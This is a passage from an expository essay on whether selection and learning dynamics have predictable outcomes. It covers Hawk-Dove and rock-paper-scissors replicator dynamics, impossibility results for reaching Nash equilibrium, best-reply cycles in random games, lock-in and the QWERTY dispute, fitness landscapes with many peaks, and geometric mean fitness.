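Over long periods the two parts probably have to offset each other. A population whose members left just 1% more surviving offspring than needed to replace themselves would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, but crowding, predators or disease would stop that growth long before then. The American Society of Naturalists describes work by Engen and Sæther (2024) that formalises this idea, in which an equal deterioration of the environment usually balances the gains from selection. A type can therefore keep improving relative to its ancestors without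 any lasting rise in the population's average fitness.

### When success is guaranteed

The takeover example assumes that fitnesses never change, the best type is already present, the population is too large for luck to matter, and time is unlimited. Under these assumptions and without mutation, the best of any finite number of types always takes over, and average fitness settles at that type's fitness. If several types tie for best, they share the population in the same proportions, relative to one another, as at the start.

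With mutation, the population is guaranteed to approach one particular mixture of types. For this to happen from every starting point, fitnesses and mutation rates must stay constant, each type must sometimes produce offspring like itself, and every type must be able to give rise to every other over enough rounds. Harris proves a related result for types that design their own successors. If fitness has an upper limit and every type has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of faithful copies, fitness settles at the highest value the process can reach.

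The best type also dominates the mixture if it copies itself accurately enough. Let *f* be its fitness, *g* the fitness of the next best type, and *u* the fraction of its offspring that mutate. Average fitness at balance is at least *f*(1 − *u*), so the best type's share is at least 1 − *uf*/(*f* − *g*). If the best type is 1% fitter than the next best, this bound guarantees it 99% of the population only if no more than about one in 10,000 of its offspring mutate.

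## Check whether success depends on what others do

A fixed scale of fitness works only if a type does equally well whatever surrounds it. Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are, so each round of selection can change the fitness ranking for the next. Games are the usual models for this, because a player's payoff depends on what the others choose. Depending on the payoffs, one type may take over, several may persist together, or their frequencies may cycle indefinitely.

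### Hawks and doves settle into a mixture

In the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model in evolutionary biology, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, which lowers its payoff by 4. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each gets 1 on average.

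Let *h* be the share of hawks, and suppose animals meet at random. A hawk's average payoff is −*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 3*h*, and a dove's is 1 − *h*. The hawks' lead is therefore 1 − 2*h*.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Hawks' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.70 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 0.01 | −0.98 |

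Suppose that each unit of payoff adds 1% to an animal's offspring. Rare hawks then have an advantage of almost 1%, much like type A in the takeover example. They grow from 1% to 10% of the population in about 265 rounds, compared with 241 for A. Their advantage shrinks as they spread, so they reach 49% after about 1,100 rounds and never pass 50%. Someone who had watched only the first 265 rounds would probably have forecast a takeover. A population that starts with 99% hawks also approaches 50%, but from above.

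The half-and-half mixture is as predictable as A's victory was, because the population reaches it from any starting share of hawks except 0% and 100%. When the share of hawks is *h*, the average payoff is 1 − 2*h*². It therefore falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 as hawks spread from a rare start, much as average fitness fell when selfishness spread.

A type can take over even if its fitness changes as it spreads. If an injury costs only 1, two hawks get 0.5 each, and a hawk does better than a dove against either opponent. Its lead shrinks from 1 to 0.5 as hawks spread but never reaches zero, so hawks replace doves completely. A shrinking advantage prevents a takeover only if it becomes a disadvantage before the favoured type has replaced the others.

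The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Suppose that an injury again reduces an animal's payoff by 4, but the animals of one population meet only those of another. The hawks' lead in the first population is now 1 − 2*k*, where *k* is the share of hawks in the second. More hawks in one population favour doves in the other, which in turn favours hawks in the first. The even mixture is therefore unstable, and the population that starts with more hawks ends up all hawks while the other ends up all doves.

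### Rock-paper-scissors never settles

Now suppose three types play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0. The population shares of rock, paper and scissors are *r*, *p* and *s*. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average payoff is *s* − *p*. Paper's is *r* − *s*, and scissors' is *p* − *r*. The population's average payoff is always zero, because every win has a matching loss.

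In continuous-time replicator dynamics, each type's growth rate in this game equals its payoff, because the average payoff is zero. If the population starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, paper grows at a rate of 0.4 and scissors shrink at the same rate. Rock declines once paper is more common than scissors. Scissors begin to recover once paper is more common than rock, and their spread later allows rock to increase again.

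The three growth rates always add up to zero:

(*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*) = 0.

The growth rate of the product *rps* is the sum of the growth rates of *r*, *p* and *s*. That sum is zero, so the product stays at its starting value of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Equal shares would give a product of 1/27, or about 0.037, so this population can never reach them. If any type died out, the product would be zero, so no type can die out. Instead, the shares cycle forever, and each type rises to 60% and falls to about 12.6% in every cycle.

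Equal shares are the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by switching alone, but the population circles this equilibrium without getting any closer to it.

A perfect loop needs exactly balanced payoffs. If a win gains *w* and a loss costs *l*, the product grows at the rate

(*w* − *l*)(1 − 3(*rp* + *ps* + *sr*)).

The second factor is zero at equal shares and positive everywhere else. If a win adds slightly more than a loss subtracts, the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to equal shares. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the population spirals outwards, and each type in turn comes closer to extinction.

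Dividing time into rounds also turns the loop into an outward spiral. If a unit of payoff changes growth by 1% per round, the first round multiplies the product by 1.004 × 0.996 = 0.999984, so the spiral is very slow. If a unit changes growth by 50%, the first round multiplies the product by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the spiral is much faster. Anyone who predicts endless cycles therefore has to say how large each round's change is, as well as who beats whom.

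### What holds in larger games

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. With more than three types, the paths in such games can be much more complicated than a loop, and even chaotic. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, worked out what replicator dynamics does in all of them. If the game has an equilibrium that includes every type, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, which mathematicians call Poincaré recurrence.

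The proof uses two facts. In suitable coordinates (the logarithms of the ratios between shares), the process can stretch and bend a cloud of starting points but never changes its volume. A conserved quantity like *rps* also keeps each path in a bounded region. If a small cloud is tracked at regular intervals, its positions all have the same volume, so a bounded region cannot hold infinitely many of them unless two overlap. Running those two back in time until the earlier one is the starting cloud shows that a later position overlaps the starting cloud. The argument sets no limit on how long this return takes.

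Boone and Piliouras show that if no equilibrium includes every type, the types missing from all equilibria die out. Suppose a fourth type joins the game and loses to rock, paper and scissors. Its odds against the rest of the population shrink by a constant proportion per unit of time, just as B's did against A. Meanwhile, the other three usually keep circling. So one type's disappearance can be inevitable even though no type will ever win.

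The long-run averages are also predictable. Rock's growth rate is *s* − *p*, and its share returns to where it began after a complete lap, so its growth rate must average zero over the lap. Scissors and paper must then have the same average share. The same reasoning applied to paper shows that rock and scissors do too, so each type averages one third. In larger zero-sum games with an equilibrium that includes every type, the average mixture also approaches an equilibrium. Each share stays away from zero, so its average growth rate must tend to zero, which means that in the long run every type earns the same against the average mixture.

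An average of one third is little help in predicting next year's share, which could be anywhere from 12.6% to 60% in the example. Guarantees about averages are also weaker outside zero-sum games. Many learning rules have "no regret", meaning that in the long run a player earns at least as much per round as any single move would have earned against the same play by opponents. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues cite a well-known result that in any finite game, the average play of such learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one move. That set can be much larger than the set of Nash equilibria. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found cases in which players have no regret while using only moves that always earn less than some other move.

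### Could a better rule always reach equilibrium?

Replicator dynamics is only one way for players to adjust. Economists have often defended the Nash equilibrium by saying that players will reach it eventually. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that for some games no adjustment rule can get players there, under a strict definition of convergence. Its example has two players with three moves each. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

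| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

If both players use their first move, neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The column player would do just as well with the third move, or with any random mixture of the first and third, and all of these are equilibria too. When the column player uses only the third move, the row player does equally well with the first or second. Following such ties through six steps leads back to the start, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

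The theorem covers deterministic rules in which a small change in the players' strategies makes only a small change in what they play next. Under the rule, players who start at an equilibrium must stay there. The rule must also have a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere except at equilibria and has the same value at every point on the ring.

Suppose such a rule existed. The space of all possible strategies has no holes, so a surface can span the ring like a soap film on a loop of wire. The rule moves every point of the film that is not on the ring to lower values of the function, until the whole film lies inside a thin tube around the ring. The ring's points are at rest and a continuous rule cannot tear the film, so the film still spans the ring. But an untorn film cannot span the ring without crossing the hole in the middle, which is outside the tube. So no such rule can exist.

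The game is degenerate, meaning its ring depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the ring into separate points. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues describe a simple rule that does converge. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) separates three definitions of convergence. The weakest requires every path to end at an equilibrium. A stronger one adds a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere except at equilibria. The impossibility theorem uses the strongest, which also requires every equilibrium to be a rest point and the function to have the same value at connected equilibria. The straight-line rule meets the two weaker definitions in every game, including the one with the ring.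 It fails the strongest in that game because some paths go from near one point on the ring to another, although the function should have the same value at both.

Small errors could push the players along the ring to a place where the rule carries them away again, and this could repeat forever. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every deterministic process of this kind approaches a set of states that it could keep revisiting with the help of arbitrarily small nudges, and *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* applies his theorem to games. In the game with the ring, that set always contains more than the equilibria.

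Two extensions do not depend on exact ties. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching. The argument works for gains up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and it covers a range of games around the original one. But it makes the stronger assumption that the rule treats all approximate equilibria as resting points. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) finds a similar barrier in zero-sum games where players can only check whether small changes in strategy would help them. This barrier also remains when the payoffs change slightly.

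This doesn't rule out learning that involves chance. Players who keep switching to random strategies will eventually get close to an equilibrium, although Milionis and colleagues note that this may take exponentially long.

The straight-line rule has a different weakness, because players must already know the equilibrium they are heading for. Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step of the rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium. The direction of the step defines a line, and a fast method can find any equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute the step would therefore give a fast way to find equilibria in general, which most computer scientists consider unlikely to exist. It would prove that P = PPAD, where P contains the problems that computers can solve quickly and PPAD contains those that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.

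They also built a more elaborate rule that divides the space into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and blends the directions near the borders. A fast way to compute that rule would make it possible to tell quickly whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which would imply another unlikely result, NP = RP. More generally, they proved that no convergent rule can have both steps and a Lyapunov function that are quick to compute, unless PPAD and CLS, two classes of problems that most experts think differ, are the same.

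Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps converges in every game unless P = PPAD. They did not prove this, and they showed that the usual method of proof is unlikely to work, because such a rule might need exponentially many steps and so would not immediately give a fast way to find equilibria. For the claim that players will "eventually get there", the theorem therefore matters less than the lack of any known rule that players could follow and that converges in every game.

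### How often learning fails in random games

A failure in one carefully built game does not show that failure is common. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2018) measures how common it is among two-player games with random payoffs. The paper starts with a simple rule in which players take turns and each chooses the best reply to the other's last move. Play then either stops at a pure equilibrium, where each player sticks to one move, or repeats a cycle of best replies.

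In a two-player game with two moves each and unrelated payoffs, there are 16 equally likely patterns of best replies, and two of them (12.5%) form a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no pure equilibrium. Cycles are even more common when one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

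Pangallo and colleagues then tested whether cycles predict failure under more realistic rules. They generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves each and ran six learning rules on them from 100 starting points per game. The rules included replicator dynamics, reinforcement learning (repeating moves that have worked well) and a rule where players try to think one step ahead of their opponents. They predicted each game's failure rate by dividing the number of moves per player in cycles by the sum of that number and the number of pure equilibria. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle of two moves per player has a predicted rate of 2/3.

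When games with the same set of cycles and equilibria were averaged together, the predictions explained more than 75% of the variation in failure for each of the six rules. They are much less reliable for a single game. Players sometimes escape a cycle because a second-best reply has almost as high a payoff as the best one, and some rules can settle on a mixture of moves even when there is no pure equilibrium. When learning failed, play was typically chaotic and did not follow the cycles closely.

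More importantly, real games may not resemble random ones. Pangallo and colleagues compare their method to the ecologist Robert May's work on random ecosystems, which suggested that large ecosystems should be unstable. Many real ones seem stable, so ecologists had to ask how they differ from random ones. Similarly, people may design markets and auctions in ways that avoid cycles. Potential games, for example, have no cycles. The simulations are therefore good evidence against assuming that learners will reach equilibrium in a complicated, competitive game, but they do not show how often learners fail to do so in any actual market.

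Results are very different for games with more players. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) studied games without ties that have at least one pure equilibrium. They call a game connected if some sequence of best replies leads from every state that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. With many players and comparatively few moves each, all but a tiny fraction of these games are connected, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as players are added.

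Most of these games still contain cycles, and potential games are extremely rare among them. But with many players, several of them usually have a better move at any given state in a cycle, and some of those moves lead out of it. Players can use these moves by following a simple rule in which, each round, every player switches to a best reply with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their last move. In a connected game, this rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium and stays there.

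The randomness in that rule is essential. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of taking turns in large games with more than two players. If players move in a fixed order, play almost never reaches a pure equilibrium, because it gets trapped in a cycle. If the next player is chosen at random, play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium when one exists.

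With two players, the order of play makes no difference, because a player who moves twice in a row has nothing new to respond to. Heinrich and colleagues found that two players' chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/*m*) when each has *m* moves to choose from and *m* is large. The chance is about 32% with 30 moves each, which fits the simulations of Pangallo and colleagues. With 1,000 moves each, it is less than 6%.

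So the two sets of findings mostly concern different games. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as the number of moves grows, the connected share of two-player games with a pure equilibrium falls to zero. With three players, only about 1.3% of such games are not connected, and with four, about 0.002%. The two-player result assumes that players always choose their best reply. If they sometimes take any move that improves their payoff, they can reach a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one.

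These results do not show that learners must reach equilibrium. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no rule this simple leads to equilibrium in every game that has a pure one. Johnston and colleagues also do not estimate how long reaching equilibrium takes.

About 42% of large random games that have a pure equilibrium have more than one. If such a game is connected, play can reach any of these equilibria from any state that is not itself an equilibrium, and chance helps determine which one it reaches, as in Pólya's urn.

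## Check whether the starting point decides the result

A process can end in different places even if chance plays no part and every step is an improvement. An example is gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a curve. It measures the slope at the current point, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Suppose the curve is

*f*(*x*) = (*x*² − 1)² + 0.3*x*.

The curve's slope is 4*x*³ − 4*x* + 0.3, which is zero at the bottoms of two valleys, at about −1.04 and 0.96, and at the top of the ridge between them, at about 0.075. The left valley is better because the curve falls to −0.31 there, but only to 0.29 in the right one. If each step subtracts 0.01 times the slope from *x*, a start at 0.08 ends near 0.96, while a start at 0.07 ends near −1.04. A process that reaches the worse valley stays there because every small step out of it goes uphill.

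If starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, about 48% lie to the right of the ridge and end in the worse valley. This percentage depends on the range as well as the curve. It would be 96% between 0 and 2, and zero between −2 and 0. Anyone forecasting the outcome therefore needs to state where real processes of this kind tend to begin.

Whether the process gets stuck in the worse valley also depends on the size of the steps and the shape of the curve. With steps ten times as large, a process that starts at 2 jumps to −0.43 and then settles in the better valley. If the last term of the formula were 1.6*x* instead of 0.3*x*, the right-hand valley would disappear, and small steps would lead to the same minimum from every start. Random jolts can also push a process over a ridge, but this may take a very long time.

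### A better option that cannot spread while it is rare

Games can have the same kind of trap. Suppose type A hunts deer, which takes two hunters, and type B catches rabbits alone. An A gets 4 if it meets another A and nothing if it meets a B, while a B always gets 3. If individuals meet at random and the share of A is *x*, A's average payoff is 4*x*, which is more than 3 only if *x* is above 75%. Under replicator dynamics, a population that starts with 76% As therefore ends up all A, and one that starts with 74% ends up all B.

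Everyone would be better off if the whole population were A, but a few As cannot bring that about. In the takeover example, A's basin of attraction contained every share above zero, so A could start at one in a million and still win. Here the basin contains only shares above 75%. If every starting share were equally likely, A would have a 25% chance of winning, but a new type usually starts with very few members, so A would almost never win in practice.

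The average payoff can fall along the way. From a start of 74% As, it drops from 2.97 to 2.44 before recovering to 3. But the quantity 2*x*² − 3*x*, a potential like the one for the ten drivers, rises from every start. It peaks at 0 when everyone is B and at −1 when everyone is A, so the higher peak is all B, the state that pays less.

The threshold applies when individuals meet at random. But if more than 75% of each A's meetings are with other As, A does better than B even when As make up only 1% of the population. A small group that deals mostly with its own members can therefore grow where scattered individuals would fail.

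Changing who meets whom can remove a poor outcome. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one round, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors only 1 each. The players began with random strategies and repeatedly adjusted them in whatever direction most increased their own payoff against their current partner. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended only slightly above 1, because few pairs learned to cooperate. When the simulation reshuffled partners before every adjustment, the whole population eventually cooperated and the average reached 3. McAvoy and colleagues caution that more partners do not help in every game, and that slightly larger groups may not be enough.

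### Variety disappears, but the start picks the survivor

Haploid organisms carry one copy of each chromosome. Suppose that such a species has two genes, one with variants A and a, the other with variants B and b, and that fitness depends on the combination:

| | B | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| a | 1.00 | 1.01 |

If the genes mix freely, A is fitter on average than a when B makes up more than 25% of the variants of its gene. Likewise, B is fitter than b when A is above 25%. A and B take over if both start at 30%, but a and b take over if A and B both start at 20%, even though AB is the fittest combination. Average fitness rises in both cases.

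When A and B are both at exactly 25%, all four variants do equally well and the population stays mixed. But a slight excess of B favours A, and more A then favours B, so any small disturbance grows. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) compares such a state to a coin standing on its edge.

A theorem shows that two genes with any number of variants almost always end up with one variant each. It treats each gene as a player, its variants as moves, and the fitness of the combination as the payoff to both players. It requires that no two entries in the same row or column of the fitness table are equal. The exceptional starting points have measure zero, so a start picked at random has probability zero of being one of them.

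This is surprising because such games can have an enormous number of mixed resting points. The proof relies on earlier work showing that every path settles at a single resting point. Near each mixed resting point, deviations grow in at least one direction, so the starts that lead to it fill no volume, just as a line on a map covers no area. There may be infinitely many of these points, but countably many small neighbourhoods cover them all, and countably many sets of zero volume have zero volume in total.

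Biologists had long believed that selection alone could not maintain a stable mixture of variants in haploids, but a 2014 commentary noted that there seemed to be no formal proof. The theorem provides one for two genes under weak selection, with fixed fitnesses, no mutation and an unlimited population. Under those conditions, the loss of variety is nearly certain, but which variants survive still depends on their initial frequencies.

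Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much a random start costs in a simple game. Both players get 1 if they choose the first option, *w* if they choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. With *w* above 1 and each player's initial mixture chosen at random, the fraction of starts that lead to the better option is

(*w*⁴ − *w*² − *w*² ln *w*²)/(*w*² − 1)².

The table applies this formula to four values of *w*.

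| Payoff from the better option, *w* | Starts that reach it | Average loss compared with always reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% | 4% |
| 2 | 72% | 14% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% |
| 10 | 96% | 3% |

Players often miss the better option when it is only slightly better, but then they lose little, and they rarely miss it when it is far better. The average loss is greatest when the better option yields about twice as much as the other, and even then it is only about 14%. The deer hunters do worse, losing 19% on average if their starting shares are evenly spread, because catching rabbits yields 3 whatever anyone else does.

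### Increasing returns and lock-in

Some products become more useful as more people adopt them. The economist Brian Arthur showed that early accidents can decide which product wins in such markets. His model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of customer, one preferring A and the other B. Customers arrive in random order and choose once. In an invented example, customers value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for both kinds.

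At first, customers follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. If the lead reaches 21, A's extra users add 2.1 points to its value, which outweighs the 2 points by which the second kind of customer prefers B, so everyone who arrives later chooses A. The same happens for B if it gets 21 ahead. One of them will almost surely lock in the market, after 441 customers on average, and each is equally likely to win. The winner's share then tends to 100%, whereas in Pólya's urn the share can settle anywhere.

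If earlier users added nothing to a technology's value, customers would keep following their tastes, luck in the order of arrival would average out, and the market would settle at an even split. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur contrasts this with increasing returns, under which small events "are not always averaged away".

The worse technology can also win, even when chance plays no part. Suppose all customers value A at 10 plus 0.1 per earlier user, and B at 8 plus 0.2 per earlier user. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, so every later customer chooses A too. If everyone had adopted B instead, each customer from the 22nd onwards would have been better off, but no customer gains by being the first to choose B. Arthur stresses that this can happen even when every individual choice is perfectly rational.

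Lock-in becomes harder to undo as the lead grows. In the example with two kinds of customer, when A is 21 ahead, a subsidy just above 0.1 per customer would win back those who prefer B, but when A is 1,000 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 98. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that customers' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals had rejected the paper over six years, when increasing returns seemed rare, but the theory later became standard for technology markets.

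The model assumes that customers never change their minds. Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics*, let dissatisfied users switch, and found that there is always an equilibrium in which all the technologies survive. With two technologies, the ratio of their satisfied users in that equilibrium depends only on how quickly each technology's users become dissatisfied. If A's users become dissatisfied half as fast as B's, A ends up with twice as many satisfied users, whichever had the early lead. With three or more technologies there can be several equilibria, so the starting point may matter again. These results come from a model, but they show that increasing returns do not guarantee lock-in if people keep reconsidering.

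### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known alleged case of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. Typewriter makers adopted the layout in the 1870s, when jamming type bars were a problem. Typists then learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices kept buying QWERTY machines because most typists could use them. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place long after jamming stopped being a problem, even though August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within about ten days.

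The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. They found that the Navy's tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A US government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. QWERTY had also beaten several rival layouts in its early years, so a lack of alternatives alone does not explain its success.

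Their broader objection is about what counts as harmful lock-in. An encyclopaedia entry on FindLaw points out that everyone is in some sense locked in to eating and breathing, and that the term matters in economics only when lock-in shuts out something better. Liebowitz and Margolis also exclude choices that people regret only in hindsight. In their view, markets fail only if a better product is available, people know about it, and its benefits exceed the cost of switching. They expect this to be rare because anyone who could profit from a switch has a reason to organise it, for example by giving early customers discounts.

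Their criticism is convincing on QWERTY, because lock-in did harm only if a clearly better keyboard was available, and nobody has shown that Dvorak's is one. It is harder to judge how rare harmful lock-in is overall, because a technology that lost early may never have been developed enough to compare fairly with the winner.

However, a claim of inevitability can fail even if lock-in does no harm. If another layout could have become the standard in the 1870s and served equally well, QWERTY was not inevitable. Railway gauges are clearer evidence that history can decide a standard. George Stephenson used the gauge of primitive coal tramways for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and much of the world copied that gauge. Spain, Russia and India built large networks with wider tracks. Each network was under strong pressure to use a single gauge, but which one depended on the early builders'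 choice.

### Landscapes with many peaks

The geneticist Sewall Wright raised a similar worry about evolution in 1932, that natural selection may leave a population on a low peak if the fitness landscape has many. A peak is a genotype fitter than every genotype one mutation away. In the two-gene example, both AB and ab are peaks. From ab, either mutation alone lowers fitness from 1.01 to 1.00, although both together would raise it to 1.03.

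Interactions like this can also block routes to a single peak. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 experiment on five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them.

A much larger experiment suggested that Wright's worry might be exaggerated. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They made nearly all of the 262,144 possible versions, grew the bacteria with the drug, and measured fitness from how each version's frequency changed. They found 514 peaks among the 135,178 versions they analysed. Most were less fit than the ordinary gene, but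 74 were high peaks with at least 100 times its resistance to the drug.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million populations that started from random versions and moved by mutations that were almost always beneficial. Although only 14% of the peaks were high, 76.5% of the populations reached a high peak, taking between five and six steps on average. A typical high peak could be reached from 69% of the versions, compared with only 28 versions for a typical low peak. In more detailed simulations, which allowed different mutants to compete within a population, 73.1% reached a high peak.

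The start still mattered for some populations. A further test simulated 1,000 populations from each of 1,000 starting versions, and 21% of the starts never led to a high peak. From the average start, populations reached about 30 different high peaks, depending on which mutations spread first. High resistance was therefore likely from most starts, but the exact DNA sequence was hard to predict.

Later tests found that some landscapes are easier to climb than this one and others are much harder. *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025) reproduced the result and applied the same method to five other landscapes, counting the top 14% of peaks in each as high. The chance of reaching a high peak ranged from 32.4% to 96.9% across the six landscapes. Li and Zhang also found that the landscape studied by Papkou and colleagues had only 9% or 35% as many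 peaks as one with random fitness values, depending on the method of comparison. Papkou and colleagues had claimed that the numbers were about the same.

*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) reports much lower rates of reaching high peaks for the DNA sites where the proteins CRP, Fis and IHF attach to control genes. Each protein's landscape had more than 2,000 peaks, nearly as many as a random landscape, and 85% to 90% of simulated populations stopped on low peaks.

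| Landscape | Share of peaks that count as high | Simulated populations that reach one |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim resistance, versions first analysed | 14% | 76.5% |
| Trimethoprim resistance, all measured versions | 14% | 69.1% |
| Fluorescent protein from a sea anemone | 14% | 32.4% |
| Random fitness values | 14% | about 25% |
| Sites for CRP | 2.8% | 10% |
| Sites for Fis | 7.4% | 15% |
| Sites for IHF | 8.1% | 13% |

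The last three rows use a stricter standard. Westmann and colleagues counted a peak as high only if it controlled the gene more strongly than a natural site known to be strong. They also lacked reliable measurements for about 40% of the possible sequences. Even so, populations reached high peaks almost three times as often as they did after the researchers randomly shuffled the same measurements.

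The size of a peak's basin does not show how often populations will reach the peak. In these studies, a basin contains every genotype with an uphill route to the peak, so one genotype can belong to many basins. Srivastava and colleagues report that in large landscapes with random fitness values and four possible letters at each site, an average peak can be reached from about 53% of genotypes. Yet Li and Zhang found that only about a quarter of populations in random landscapes end on the top 14% of peaks. Of the six landscapes, the fluorescent protein landscape had the strongest link between a peak's height and the size of its basin, but populations reached high peaks least often there.

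Counting peaks is a better guide, at least among landscapes of the same general type. In the models that Li and Zhang tested, populations reached high peaks less often as the number of peaks increased. But some models with few peaks have a handful of strong interactions between genes that block every long uphill route. Measurement errors can create false peaks, so some real landscapes may be easier to climb than they appear.

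These maps cover only a tiny part of a genome. In the trimethoprim study, a peak is a version that none of the 27 possible single-letter changes would improve. A mutation elsewhere in the bacterium's DNA might still help, so a population that looks stuck on the map might continue to improve. But more possible mutations do not always help. In one set of model landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues describe, allowing more variants at each site created more uphill routes to the highest peak but reduced the share of uphill routes that ended there.

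## Check what a changing environment rewards

A fitness landscape describes one set of conditions, but outside the laboratory, conditions change from round to round. A type that thrives in good years may do badly in bad ones, and even the type with the highest arithmetic average fitness over the years may not win.

### Why the type with the higher average can lose

Suppose type A multiplies by 1.6 in good years and by 0.6 in bad years, both equally likely, while type B multiplies by 1.02 every year. A's average factor is 1.10, well above B's. But one good year and one bad year together multiply A's numbers by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, while two years multiply B's by about 1.04. A's long-run factor per year is the geometric mean of 1.6 and 0.6, which is the square root of 0.96, or about 0.98. Multiplying by this same factor every year would give the same long-run growth.

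Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of A's numbers rises by 0.47 in a good year and falls by 0.51 in a bad one. By the law of large numbers, its average yearly change almost surely converges to −0.02, compared with +0.02 for B, so B almost surely takes over. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, give the general rule that a population's long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of its yearly growth factor.

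A's higher average is real, but it comes from a few very lucky runs. After 100 years, A's expected numbers are about 13,800 times what they were at the start, yet a run with 50 good and 50 bad years leaves only 13% of them. If the two types start with equal numbers, the chance that A is ahead falls slowly:

| Years | Chance that A outnumbers B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

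The result also depends on all the As having their bad years together. If each A had good and bad years independently of the others, about half of a large population would multiply by 1.6 each year and half by 0.6. The total would grow by 10% a year, and A would take over. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011) warns that the geometric mean on its own "hides more than it helps". The same paper gives a useful approximation of the geometric mean, which is the ordinary mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean. For A this gives 1.10 − 0.25/2.20, or 0.986, close to the exact value of 0.980.

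A third type could beat both by hedging. If type C raises a third of its offspring in A's way and the rest in B's, it multiplies by 1.213 in good years and 0.88 in bad ones, so it grows 3.3% a year in the long run. Some bacteria hedge by keeping a few cells dormant, which helps them survive antibiotics. In an example from *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), a strain with no dormant cells has the highest average growth over a single step if antibiotics appear less than half the time, but it is certain to die out eventually.

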